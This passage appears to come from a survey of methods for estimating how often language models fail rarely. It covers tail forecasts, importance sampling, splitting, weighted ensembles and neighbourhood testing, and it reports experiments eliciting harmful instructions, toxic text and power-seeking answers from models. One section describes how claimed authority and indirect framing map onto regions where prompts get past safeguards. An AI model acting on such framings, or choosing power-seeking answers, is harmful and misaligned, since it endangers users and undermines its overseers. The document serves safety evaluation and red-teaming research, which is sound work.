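1. Draw *m* queries from the population that users will draw from, and measure the failure probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). The score rises with *p* and keeps very small probabilities apart.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries scored at least that high. This is about 1/*m* for the highest score, 2/*m* for the next, and so on.
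4. Fit the straight line ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is that share. If the tail is of the Gumbel type, the points should lie close to a line.
5. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use. Convert the score at that point, ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, back into a probability.

A straight line in step 4 means that −log *p* for the riskiest of *n* queries follows a power law in *n*. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have failure probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast keeps multiplying by 0.75:

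| Number of queries | Exponent | Failure probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

The same line can also be used to forecast the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once. This chance is 1 minus the product of the queries' (1 − *p*) values. It can be high even if no single query is very risky, because small probabilities add up.

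Jones and colleagues argue for a Gumbel-type tail by analogy. During training, a language model's average error falls as a power law in the amount of computing. They suggest that picking the riskiest of *n* queries is also a form of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. Because this is only an analogy, the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

### Accuracy of the forecasts

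In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used queries asking for instructions to make or handle 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries per substance. They tested 100 to 1,000 queries on two Claude models and their base versions to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

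Over all the settings, the Gumbel method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by 2.4 orders, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. These errors matter less than their size suggests, because many of the probabilities were minute, some far below one in a trillion, and mistaking 10⁻³⁰ for 10⁻²⁸ would not affect any decision about release.

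The method did better at forecasting the share of queries above a threshold that no test query had reached, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also used tests of 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 queries. The average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. In a separate experiment, they forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of many system prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

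For most of these results, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, which takes only a single pass through the model to compute. This shortcut understates the true failure probability, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. It also requires access to the model's word probabilities.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 complete responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for the keyword. The forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 on average, but they covered only substances for which the riskiest of 100 queries failed less than half the time. At 100 responses per query, forecasting from 1,000 queries requires as many responses as testing 100,000 queries once each, so it has no advantage over running the larger test. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing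 the number of responses by abandoning queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest, which would make the measurement a staged search. Better ways to estimate one query's failure probability would also help.

### Tests of the forecasts in 2026

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) gave the method a harder test, using prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and that the dataset's filters had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and forecast the worst case from 44 prompts. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some of the larger prompt counts. At the count with the largest error, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. The smallest and largest of these errors came from two sizes of Gemma 3, and the error did not rise or fall steadily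 with size in either model family.

A test of 44 prompts is less than half the size of the smallest that Jones and colleagues used, and ten scores out of 44 is a large share to treat as a tail. Schwarzer and Niekum also studied larger tests, forecasting the worst case among ten times as many prompts as each test contained. For a similar offensive-word measure on one model, the average forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts but too high from 5,000 and 25,000. With 5,000 prompts, it was also too high for three of four other measures, such as the length of the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some of these measures have an upper limit, so the true curve flattens while the fitted line keeps rising.

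Their mathematical analysis separates three sources of error. One is chance, which makes a forecast from only ten scores noisy. The usual way of assigning shares in step 3 also makes the forecast too high on average, even when the tail has exactly the right shape. This bias fits the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues reported, and other ways of assigning the shares would remove it. Another source of error is a tail that curves where the method assumes a straight line.

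The most dangerous source of error is a rare kind of query that the test happens to miss. If one query in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 queries in use would contain about ten. The forecast then extrapolates only from ordinary queries and can be far too low. So concentrated risk, which can make follow-up worthwhile, can also make a forecast useless. The concentrated set described earlier is an extreme case, because a random test of 100 of its queries has a 90% chance of missing all ten risky ones, which leaves only zeros to extrapolate from.

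Since no forecaster can predict a kind of query absent from its data, Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures lie closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, a cautious version of this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 3 and changed the model very little. A stronger version made the models' replies collapse, mostly into strings of asterisks.

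Angell and colleagues, who estimated the probability of any harmful response instead of one fixed sentence, got a more favourable result. They took 25 rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests and used a random 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. A random split also puts rewrites of nearly every request in both groups, so the first group could hardly have missed a whole kind of query.

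Zhou's experiments show that the shape of a tail is hard to check. Zhou used a toxicity classifier to score each of four models' replies to 30,000 prompts. The tails looked very heavy on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, but light and close to the Gumbel type after a transformation that removes those limits. This gives some support to rescaling probabilities before fitting a line, as Jones and colleagues do, though Zhou measured the toxicity of single replies, not failure probabilities.

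Small samples were also misleading. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make its tail much heavier, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference almost vanished. Zhou calculates that detecting a modest difference between two models' tails takes about 31,000 prompts per model. A tester with only ten high scores can fit a line to them but has little chance of telling whether the line is the right shape.

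### Knowing that a failure will occur and knowing where

Even an accurate forecast gives only the failure probability of the riskiest future query, not the query itself or its topic. A developer could use the forecast to delay a release or pay for more testing, but would still have to find the failure before fixing it.

The ranking by Broadwater and Broadwater, by contrast, gives the tester a list of prompts to examine, but its scores are not estimates of probability. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes searches that find extreme failures from methods that estimate their probability, and introduces RARETRAP, a method intended to do both.

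Forecasts can still help a tester decide where to search. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who can generate many attack queries with a cheap model or fewer with a better, more expensive one. They ran a small sample from each, forecast the worst query the full budget would produce, and chose the model with the higher forecast. This picked the better option in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

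They also suggest continuing the measurements after release. A developer who tracked the highest failure probability among incoming queries could update the forecast as traffic grew, and would have a record of the riskiest queries to test further.

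## Estimating rare outputs by sampling in levels

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues start from the failure probability of each test query, and measuring a small probability directly takes many samples. Statisticians have two main ways to get a better estimate from fewer samples. Importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues used on simulated agents, makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. *Splitting* starts from the original distribution and devotes most of the computation to the samples that have come closest to failing.

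### Importance sampling

The tester first chooses a substitute distribution, called the *proposal*, and draws *k* samples *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ from it. The estimate of the failure probability is

(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x*) is the probability of *x* under the original distribution, and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the proposal. If the proposal produces a particular failure 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

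The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original. Every sample would then have a weight equal to the failure probability, so a single sample would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing the failure probability, but the closer a proposal comes to it, the fewer samples the tester needs.

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many runs equals the true probability, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original can. A single run can still be far off. Suppose a query fails in two ways, type A with probability 1 in 100,000 and type B with probability 9 in 100,000, for a total of 1 in 10,000. The proposal produces type A half the time but type B only once in a million samples. In 500 samples, about 250 are type A, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimate is therefore about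 1 in 100,000, ten times too low, with an apparent standard error of under 5%. Only about 0.05% of runs include a type B failure, whose weight of 90 raises the estimate to about 18%. These rare overestimates bring the average over all runs up to the true probability.

Taking some of the samples from the original distribution limits how large the weights can get. If a tenth of them come from there, no weight can be more than 10. But the chance of seeing type B in 500 samples is still only about 0.5%.

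### Altered inputs and altered models

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on cases where the true probabilities are known. They fed three small models random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Spanish words, and always took the model's top choice for the next token, so all the randomness is in the input. A "failure" occurs when the model chooses a particular target token, which has a probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities with 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls, too few for most of the target tokens to appear even once in plain sampling.

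Two of their methods apply importance sampling to the inputs. The near-miss score is the target token's *logit*, the number a model assigns to each token before choosing the token with the highest one. One method samples an input token more often if it tends to raise that logit, treating each position separately. The other replaces one token at a time and favours whole inputs with a high logit, so it can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

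This kind of importance sampling is unbiased in principle even when the score is poor, but the program has to find inputs that produce the target token. For the rarest tokens it often found none and returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that don't need any such inputs. The better of these takes the numbers the model computes just before it chooses a token, splits each sample's numbers into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would make the model choose the target token. The estimate is biased if the two parts are not independent.

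Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling beat this recombination method, which beat plain sampling. Before scoring the methods, however, they adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, partly to remove estimates of zero. A tester with a new model doesn't know the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, fixed a bug in the recombination code and scored the unadjusted estimates on the same test. Recombination then beat both importance sampling methods on average.

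Angell and colleagues instead apply importance sampling to the responses to a single query. They sample from an altered copy of the target model that gives harmful answers more often. The method uses the judge's grade only to separate failures from passes and doesn't score near misses, so only the altered model guides the sampling toward failures. A stronger alteration produces more failures, but they resemble the target model's own failures less, which makes the importance weights more uneven. They use a tenth of the queries to choose a strength that balances these effects.

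Sampling in levels matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and saved the most responses where failures were rarest. The check on harmful requests used 10,000 plain responses per query and left out queries with no failures among those responses, so it provides little evidence about probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. One of the published estimates is 5 in a trillion, which is far too low for anyone to confirm by plain sampling.

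Angell and colleagues also blend the target model into the proposal, which keeps every response possible and the estimate unbiased. But they blend the two models one token at a time. If each model contributes half, the weight can double at every token, so the weight of a 100-token response has no practical limit. The blend therefore does more to keep the average over many runs accurate than to keep any single run accurate.

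Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) show in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* how a proposal can miss failures in practice. They used Angell and colleagues' method to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces a story with a toxicity score of at least 5. They then lowered the cut-off to 3 and reused the same samples. The true rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000, while the estimate rose only from 4.5 to 12.1. The method had tuned the proposal to the most toxic stories, so the proposal produced too few of the milder ones that now counted as failures. A developer who changes the definition of harm would need to build a new proposal and sample again.

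### Splitting a rare event into levels

Splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. If *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on are stages on the way to the failure *F*, each contained in the one before, then

P(*F*) = P(*F*₁) × P(*F*₂ | *F*₁) × … × P(*F* | last stage)

The tester estimates each factor in turn:

1. Draw *n* samples from the original distribution and give each a near-miss score.
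2. Set the first level at the score that the best tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are *n* samples again. Change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a sample back below the level.
4. Score the new samples, set the next level, and continue until enough samples fail. Multiply the shares that survived at each level.

The random changes must follow the original distribution, so that the new samples are typical of everything above the level. Engineers who study structural collapse call this method *subset simulation*.

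Suppose a tester splits a 1-in-a-million failure into six levels, each with a 1-in-10 chance of being reached from the one before, and draws 1,000 independent samples at each level. The squared relative error of each estimated share is (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. The squared errors approximately add up to 6 × 0.009 = 0.054, so the tester gets a relative error of about √0.054, or 23%, from 6,000 samples. Plain sampling has a squared relative error of about 1/(*Np*), so it needs about 18.5 million samples to reach the same error, roughly 3,000 times as many.

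Real runs save less because the altered copies still resemble each other. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) gives the usual correction, which multiplies a level's squared error by 1 + γ, where γ measures the resemblance. If γ is 3 at the five levels that use copies, the relative error rises to 43%. Plain sampling would still need 5.3 million samples to reach that error.

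The calculation also assumes that the levels lead towards all the important failures. Splitting searches broadly at the first level and uses the results to focus each later one, so a region that drops out early is unlikely to return.

### Splitting on a model's internal numbers

Step 3 is difficult with text, because changing a single word can alter the whole meaning. Parulekar and Liu instead change numbers that the model computes from the text. In Wu and Hilton's test, these are the 512 numbers computed for each input just before the model chooses a token. Parulekar and Liu fit a smooth probability distribution to these numbers, using 65,536 random inputs, and run splitting on that distribution. They use 2,000 samples and keep the best 40% at each level, so a 1-in-a-million event takes about 15 levels.

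Their near-miss score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so it reaches zero exactly at the point where the model would start to output the target. In ideal conditions, splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the target's probability under the fitted distribution, whatever the score. But the tester wants the probability for real inputs, which can be very different. For 12 target tokens on hexadecimal inputs, Parulekar and Liu varied how quickly the fitted distribution falls off at the extremes. The estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for one target with their standard choice, and for 11 with a normal distribution, which makes extreme values much rarer.

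When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did better than the recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the third. Removing the tokens with the least reliable true probabilities eliminated some of this advantage. Recombination did better when underestimates counted for more, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might prefer overestimates. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long per token as recombination.

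For the rarest tokens, even the "true" probabilities are rough. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its estimated probability has a relative error of 48%.

### Weighted ensembles

Liu and colleagues apply a method related to splitting to responses while the model is still writing them. Their *weighted ensemble* starts many responses to the same query, all with equal weight. The unaltered target model extends each by a few tokens. The program then sorts the partial responses into groups, replaces each group with about the same number of copies drawn from it, and divides the group's total weight equally among those copies. The cycle repeats until the responses are complete. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that fail.

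Suppose there are 1,000 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them look worrying. The program gives 500 places to copies of those 10, each with a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002, and 500 places to the other 990, each with a weight of 0.99/500 = 0.00198. If five of the worrying copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

Because each group's total weight stays the same, the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups. A poor grouping makes the estimate noisier, sometimes worse than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues tested several groupings on a story opening that the small model continues in a toxic way about 12.4 times per million. Each run used 14,336 samples. The last column compares how many samples plain sampling would need with how many the weighted ensemble needs for the same precision.

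| How the program groups partial stories | Average estimate, per million | Spread between runs | Samples for plain sampling ÷ samples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal numbers at first, toxicity score later | 12.9 | ±20.0 | 2.16 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 18.6 | ±47.9 | 0.38 |
| Random | 21.4 | ±70.0 | 0.18 |

The best grouping only halved the number of samples, and the estimates from its runs were typically off by more than the true rate. Liu and colleagues chose internal numbers for the early stages because the toxicity score measures how toxic the text already is, and the toxicity of a short opening does little to predict the toxicity of what follows.

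With the toxicity score, about 97% of the samples ended as toxic stories, compared with 77% for the best grouping, yet the estimate was less precise than one from plain sampling. Many of these stories probably grew from the same few openings, so they provided little independent evidence. The toxicity score is therefore useful for finding examples of toxic stories, but not for estimating how often they occur.

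By the same measure, Angell and colleagues' method scores about 0.6 on this task, also worse than plain sampling. The average estimates are weaker evidence of which method is more accurate, because the true rate is based on about 13 failures in a million samples and is uncertain by about 28%.

Liu and colleagues also tested StrongREJECT's harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 responses per run. In three categories of harm, the weighted ensemble's average estimate was off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But the failures were not very rare, making up between 0.25% and 3.8% of responses. In the two categories where failures were more common, the estimates from the five runs varied at least as much as estimates from plain samples of the same size would. In the category where failures were rarest, they varied less, but five runs are too few to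 measure the improvement well.

| Study | What varies at random | What guides the sampling | Unbiased with a poor guide? | True rates in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Input | Target token's logit | In principle, but often returns zero | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 |
| Angell and colleagues | Response | Altered model | Yes, if it can produce every failure | Checked down to about 1 in 10,000 |
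| Parulekar and Liu | Input | Target token's lead over the others | Only for the fitted distribution | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Response | Internal numbers, then harm score | Yes | About 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 26 |

The best version of each of the four methods needs access to the model's internals. A weighted ensemble can run without that access, using only the harm score, but this version did worse than plain sampling on the toxic stories.

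### Levels that lead away from the failures

*The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017; journal version 2019) gives examples in which splitting goes wrong because the score is misleading. The simplest can be pictured as a machine with two parts. Each part has one random input, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Part A fails when its input exceeds 4, part B fails when its input exceeds 5, and the machine fails if either part does. Part A has a failure probability of about 32 in a million and part B about 0.3 in a million, so part A causes about 99% of the machine's failures.

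The near-miss score is the smaller of the two parts' safety margins:

| Input | Chance of a higher input | Part A's margin | Part B's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| 3.5 | 0.023% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0 (fails) | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | Failed | 0 (fails) |

Part A's margin shrinks slowly until its input reaches 3.5, then drops to zero almost at once, while part B's margin shrinks quickly at first and slowly after 2. With 500 samples per level, the first cut keeps roughly equal numbers from each side. The second cut is at a margin of about 0.27, which a sample on part B's side reaches at an input of 2.3 and one on part A's side reaches at 3.7. On average, only half a sample out of 500 reaches 3.7 on part A's side. Usually none do, so all the surviving samples are on part B's side. The later levels then move these samples towards an input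 of 5, away from nearly all the failures.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran subset simulation on this example 100 times, and 77 runs missed the main failure region. A run that misses it should give an estimate of about 0.3 in a million, more than 100 times lower than the true value of 32 in a million. Although hardly any single run came close to the true value, the average over all 100 runs was reasonably close at 24 in a million, so the other 23 runs must have averaged about 100 in a million.

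A run that goes wrong can also look precise. The standard error formula uses only the shares that survived at each level, which look normal on part B's side, and it has no term for a region the samples never reached. For an estimate of 0.3 in a million, it gives a relative error of about 34% before the correction for resemblance. Breitung adds that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable even when the samples miss nothing. The intervals assume a symmetric bell curve, but the estimates from 500 runs on a standard problem were strongly skewed.

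In another example, one input follows a normal distribution up to 3.5 and has a much heavier tail beyond it. The early levels follow the pattern near the centre, which leads the search in one direction, but the heavy tail makes failures more likely in another. *Subset sampling method*, part of the documentation for the reliability software OpenTURNS, warns about such counterexamples. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) still list failures in several separate regions as a prominent challenge.

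Splitting could fail in the same way on language models. Suppose some harmful responses become steadily ruder from the first sentence, while others are polite until a dangerous instruction at the end. A harm score applied to partial responses would favour the rude ones at every level. If most failures are the polite kind, the run could drop them early and produce a probability estimate that is far too low. A weighted ensemble reduces this risk somewhat because it allocates samples to every group, including those that look harmless.

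### Checks on a small estimate

Independent restarts can reveal that a run missed something by chance. In the two-part machine, ten restarts have a 93% chance of including at least one that finds part A's failures, and a run that finds them will usually give an estimate hundreds of times higher than the runs that don't. The tester should then average all ten, since throwing out the unusual result would remove the run that found the main region.

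Repeating an estimate doesn't reveal an error that every run shares. Parulekar and Liu repeated their estimates for 264 cases five times each. Runs for the same token typically agreed to within a factor of about 1.3, but the estimates' errors typically varied between tokens by a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and type of input. All the runs used the same fitted distribution, so they repeated its errors. The usual checks on the random changes also found no problems, even in runs whose estimates were far too low.

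Plain samples are a better check on shared mistakes because they don't depend on the score, the proposal or the fitted distribution. The machine's true failure probability is 32 in a million, so 94,000 plain samples have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. If the splitting estimate of 0.3 in a million were right, that chance would be about 3%, so a single failure would be strong evidence against the estimate. The check takes about 27 times as many samples as one splitting run, but far fewer than plain sampling would need to measure the probability precisely.

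A check that takes less compute is to compare splitting with plain sampling on a milder event that plain sampling can measure. This would find some errors, but not the one in the two-part machine. There, the two methods still agree at a margin of 0.3, which about 2.3% of samples reach, and the error appears only in later levels.

Testers can also make the search itself less likely to lose a region. More samples per level or larger random changes would help, but Kinnear and DiazDelaO point out that the tester can't know in advance how much is enough. Their own method divides the inputs into areas and runs separate levels in each, so each sample is compared only with others in its area. Or testers can repeat the run with a different near-miss score. Breitung notes that many scores can describe the same boundary between passing and failing. The true probability doesn't depend on which score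 the tester picks, so if two scores give very different estimates, at least one estimate is wrong.

Plain samples provide only a weak check on estimates for the rarest failures. By the 3/*n* rule, a million samples without a failure would still be consistent with a true probability of about 3 in a million, so an estimate of 1 in a billion could be 3,000 times too low without contradicting the samples.

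## How far neighbours of a failure also fail

The focused stage of testing depends on local smoothness, meaning that similar inputs give similar results. A tester can check this by experiment. Breitung's counterexamples show that a score for how close an input came to failing can mislead even when the inputs are plain numbers. When the inputs are text, the tester also has to decide what makes two of them similar.

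### A test of local smoothness

To measure how often neighbours of a failure also fail, the tester takes failures from the broad stage, draws new queries within a set distance of each, and divides the failure rate of these new queries by the base rate. The result is the lift from testing near a failure, and it applies only to the distance used. That distance might measure differences in wording (how many words differ), meaning (how far apart two embeddings are), activations (the numbers the target model computes as it reads a query) or behaviour (which other models fail on each query).

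Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and the broad stage has found ten failures. The tester runs 30 neighbours of each once, for 300 tests in total. If nearness makes no difference, the expected number of failures is 0.3, and the chance of two or more is under 4%. If neighbours fail at 10 times the base rate, the expected number is 3 and the chance of two or more is 80%. A rate 3 times the base rate would be useful too, but would produce two or more failures only 23% of the time. The number of tests needed rises as the base rate falls, so at 1 in 100,000 the same experiment takes 30,000 tests.

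The neighbours also have to be a fair sample. If the tester asks a question writer for harder variants, the failure rate may rise because the variants are harder rather than because they are close to the original failure. Thirty neighbours of one failure also tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less evidence than one neighbour from each of 30 different failures.

A finer test measures how quickly the resemblance fades with distance. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts, fits the curve ρ(*d*) = e^(−*d*/*a*) to pairs of prompts, where *d* is the distance between their embeddings, ρ is the correlation between their accuracies, and *a* is the distance at which that correlation falls to about 37%. A simpler calculation measures every prompt against one overall average, which produces spurious negative correlations when the prompts fall into groups with different averages. The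 fitted curve never goes below zero, so it can't show these, but it can't show real negative correlations either. *SAGE* used 58 to 96 prompts per task, all good enough to enter the program's pool of best prompts, so its curves describe good prompts better than bad ones.

### ProbeLLM's assumption

Huang and colleagues state local smoothness as a formal assumption behind ProbeLLM's local mode. Around any failure, they assume, there is a neighbourhood in which every query fails with probability at least *p*_min, which is greater than zero. If the program tests *n* independent variants from that neighbourhood, the chance of at least one more failure is then at least 1 − (1 − *p*_min)^*n*:

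| *p*_min | 5 variants | 20 variants | 100 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% |

The bound is correct, but it guarantees almost nothing when *p*_min is near zero. The assumption that *p*_min is above zero holds almost everywhere, including around queries that pass, because a model that samples its words at random gives nearly every possible response some small probability. Local testing is worthwhile only if the failure rate in the neighbourhood exceeds the base rate, and the theorem doesn't include the base rate.

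Huang and colleagues justify the assumption by citing earlier work in which failures clustered, and they take *p*_min as given in their proof. A tester doesn't need to know this minimum, because the same formula holds exactly with the average failure rate if the variants are independent random draws from the neighbourhood. ProbeLLM already records the result of every local test, so measuring that average requires no additional tests. To calculate the lift, the tester also needs the unguided baseline, which is missing from the ProbeLLM experiment.

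The theorem also treats one more failure as enough to identify a failure mode. But a model can fail on two neighbouring questions for different reasons, so someone still has to compare the errors.

### Neighbours in meaning

Broadwater and Broadwater came close to running the test on real prompts. For each prompt whose first five responses all passed, they found the 20 prompts nearest in meaning and counted how many had failed. They excluded neighbours with the same intent, so a prompt could not rank highly just because a reworded copy had failed.

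Among the tenth of Qwen's clean prompts with the most failing neighbours, 183 of 493 (37.1%) failed in the 150-response run, compared with 16.0% of all its clean prompts, a lift of 2.31. For Gemma, 39 of 561 (7.0%) failed, compared with 3.8% of all clean prompts, a lift of 1.82. Failures therefore cluster by meaning in this benchmark, but only loosely, since most of the prompts selected for each model passed all 150 responses.

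The same data allow a comparison of several distances, again using the top tenth of each ranking:

| How the clean prompts are ranked | Lift, Qwen | Lift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Similarity to the nearest failing prompt | 2.38 | 1.59 |
| Average similarity to the five nearest failing prompts | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Trained predictor, embeddings only | 2.44 | 1.73 |
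| Trained predictor, length, readability and other text measurements only | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| Trained predictor, the benchmark's own labels only | 1.25 | 1.50 |

For Qwen, surface features of the text worked as well as meaning, while for Gemma they were hardly better than chance. The best distance can therefore differ between models tested on the same prompts. However, Gemma's lifts of 1.73 and 1.12 correspond to only 37 and 24 failing prompts, so luck may explain some of the gap.

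Counting failing neighbours also becomes less useful as failures become rarer. Qwen failed on 13.5% of the prompts in the first five responses, so a typical prompt had two or three failing neighbours. Gemma failed on 1.5%, so the average was 0.3. If only one prompt in 1,000 had failed, the average would be about 0.02. Roughly 98% of prompts would then have no failing neighbour, and the rule could not rank them. Similarity to the nearest failure would still rank every prompt, but the ranking would depend on a handful of failures.

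### Rewrites of the same question

A stricter test changes only how a question is presented. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and checked its answers to six published rewrites of each. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly but got 193 of their 2,394 rewrites wrong, or 8.1%.

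In their counts, 625 pairs of rewrites of the same question had one failure and one pass, and 170 had two failures. So if one rewrite of a question fails, another rewrite of it fails about 35% of the time, a lift of 4.4. Part of this lift comes from the original questions, some of which the model had answered by only a narrow margin. Some of the rewrites may also have changed the task. In an AI-assisted audit of 600 rewrites, every example of three of the six types failed a strict check that the task was unchanged.

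On a second test of logical reading, Hu and colleagues put the four answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in only one and none failed in all four. A rewrite that failed in one order also failed in any given other order about 11% of the time, well above the 2.5% failure rate they measured on an earlier set of rewrites from the same test. A neighbour can therefore be several times as likely to fail as an average query and still pass nine times in ten. A tester who changes a failing query slightly and gets a good answer should rerun the original before dismissing the failure as a fluke.

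Hu and colleagues also tried measuring distance with activations. Their score combines the margin by which the model answered the original question, how far the rewrite moves the activations at layer 52 of 64, and how much that distance grows by layer 54. A randomly chosen failing rewrite scored higher than a randomly chosen passing one about 95% of the time. The choice of layer matters a great deal, since the distance at the middle of the network ranked the failing rewrite higher only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They picked layers 52 to 54 using the same questions, so the 95% is somewhat inflated.

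They then used the score to guide a search on 241 new questions, and looked at the target model's answers to the rewrites only at the end. For each question, the program kept the four rewrites with the highest scores, wrote variants of those, and repeated this for three rounds. The failure rate was 12.6% among the first sets of four and 20.0% among the last. Rewrites with low-risk scores failed 2.5% of the time, about an eighth as often as the final set. This ratio overstates the gain over ordinary rewrites, because it compares the score's worst candidates with its best.

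The search found more individual failures but no new type of rewrite that a tester could reuse. A program sorted the high-scoring rewrites into 12 groups by the kind of change, such as swapping in synonyms or switching between active and passive voice. The strongest enrichment in any group was about 1.08, where 1 means no enrichment. Hu and colleagues suggest that failures may cut across types of wording, or that their program may have proposed too narrow a range of rewrites or grouped them badly. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

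The score also saves less computation than it seems to. Computing it requires running each rewrite through 54 of the model's 64 layers, which is most of the computation needed to answer a multiple-choice question. The score would save more on tasks with long responses or resource-intensive judging. It also requires access to the activations and a correct answer for every original question.

### Maps that keep the worst case

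*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures form continuous regions, and maps them. Each map is a grid of 625 cells. One axis measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other measures how much authority the writer claims, from none to that of an administrator. A language model places each prompt on the grid, and two judge models grade the response from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm. A program alters earlier prompts to reach new cells or to get more harmful responses, and keeps only the prompt in each cell whose response got the highest grade. A cell counts as failing if that grade is above 0.5.

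| Target model | Filled cells | Failing cells |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (94%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64%) |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 |

Failing cells fill almost all of Llama's map. On GPT-OSS-20B's map, failing and safe cells are mixed, and small changes in framing can switch the result. Munshi and colleagues also report abrupt jumps along the authority axis in all three models.

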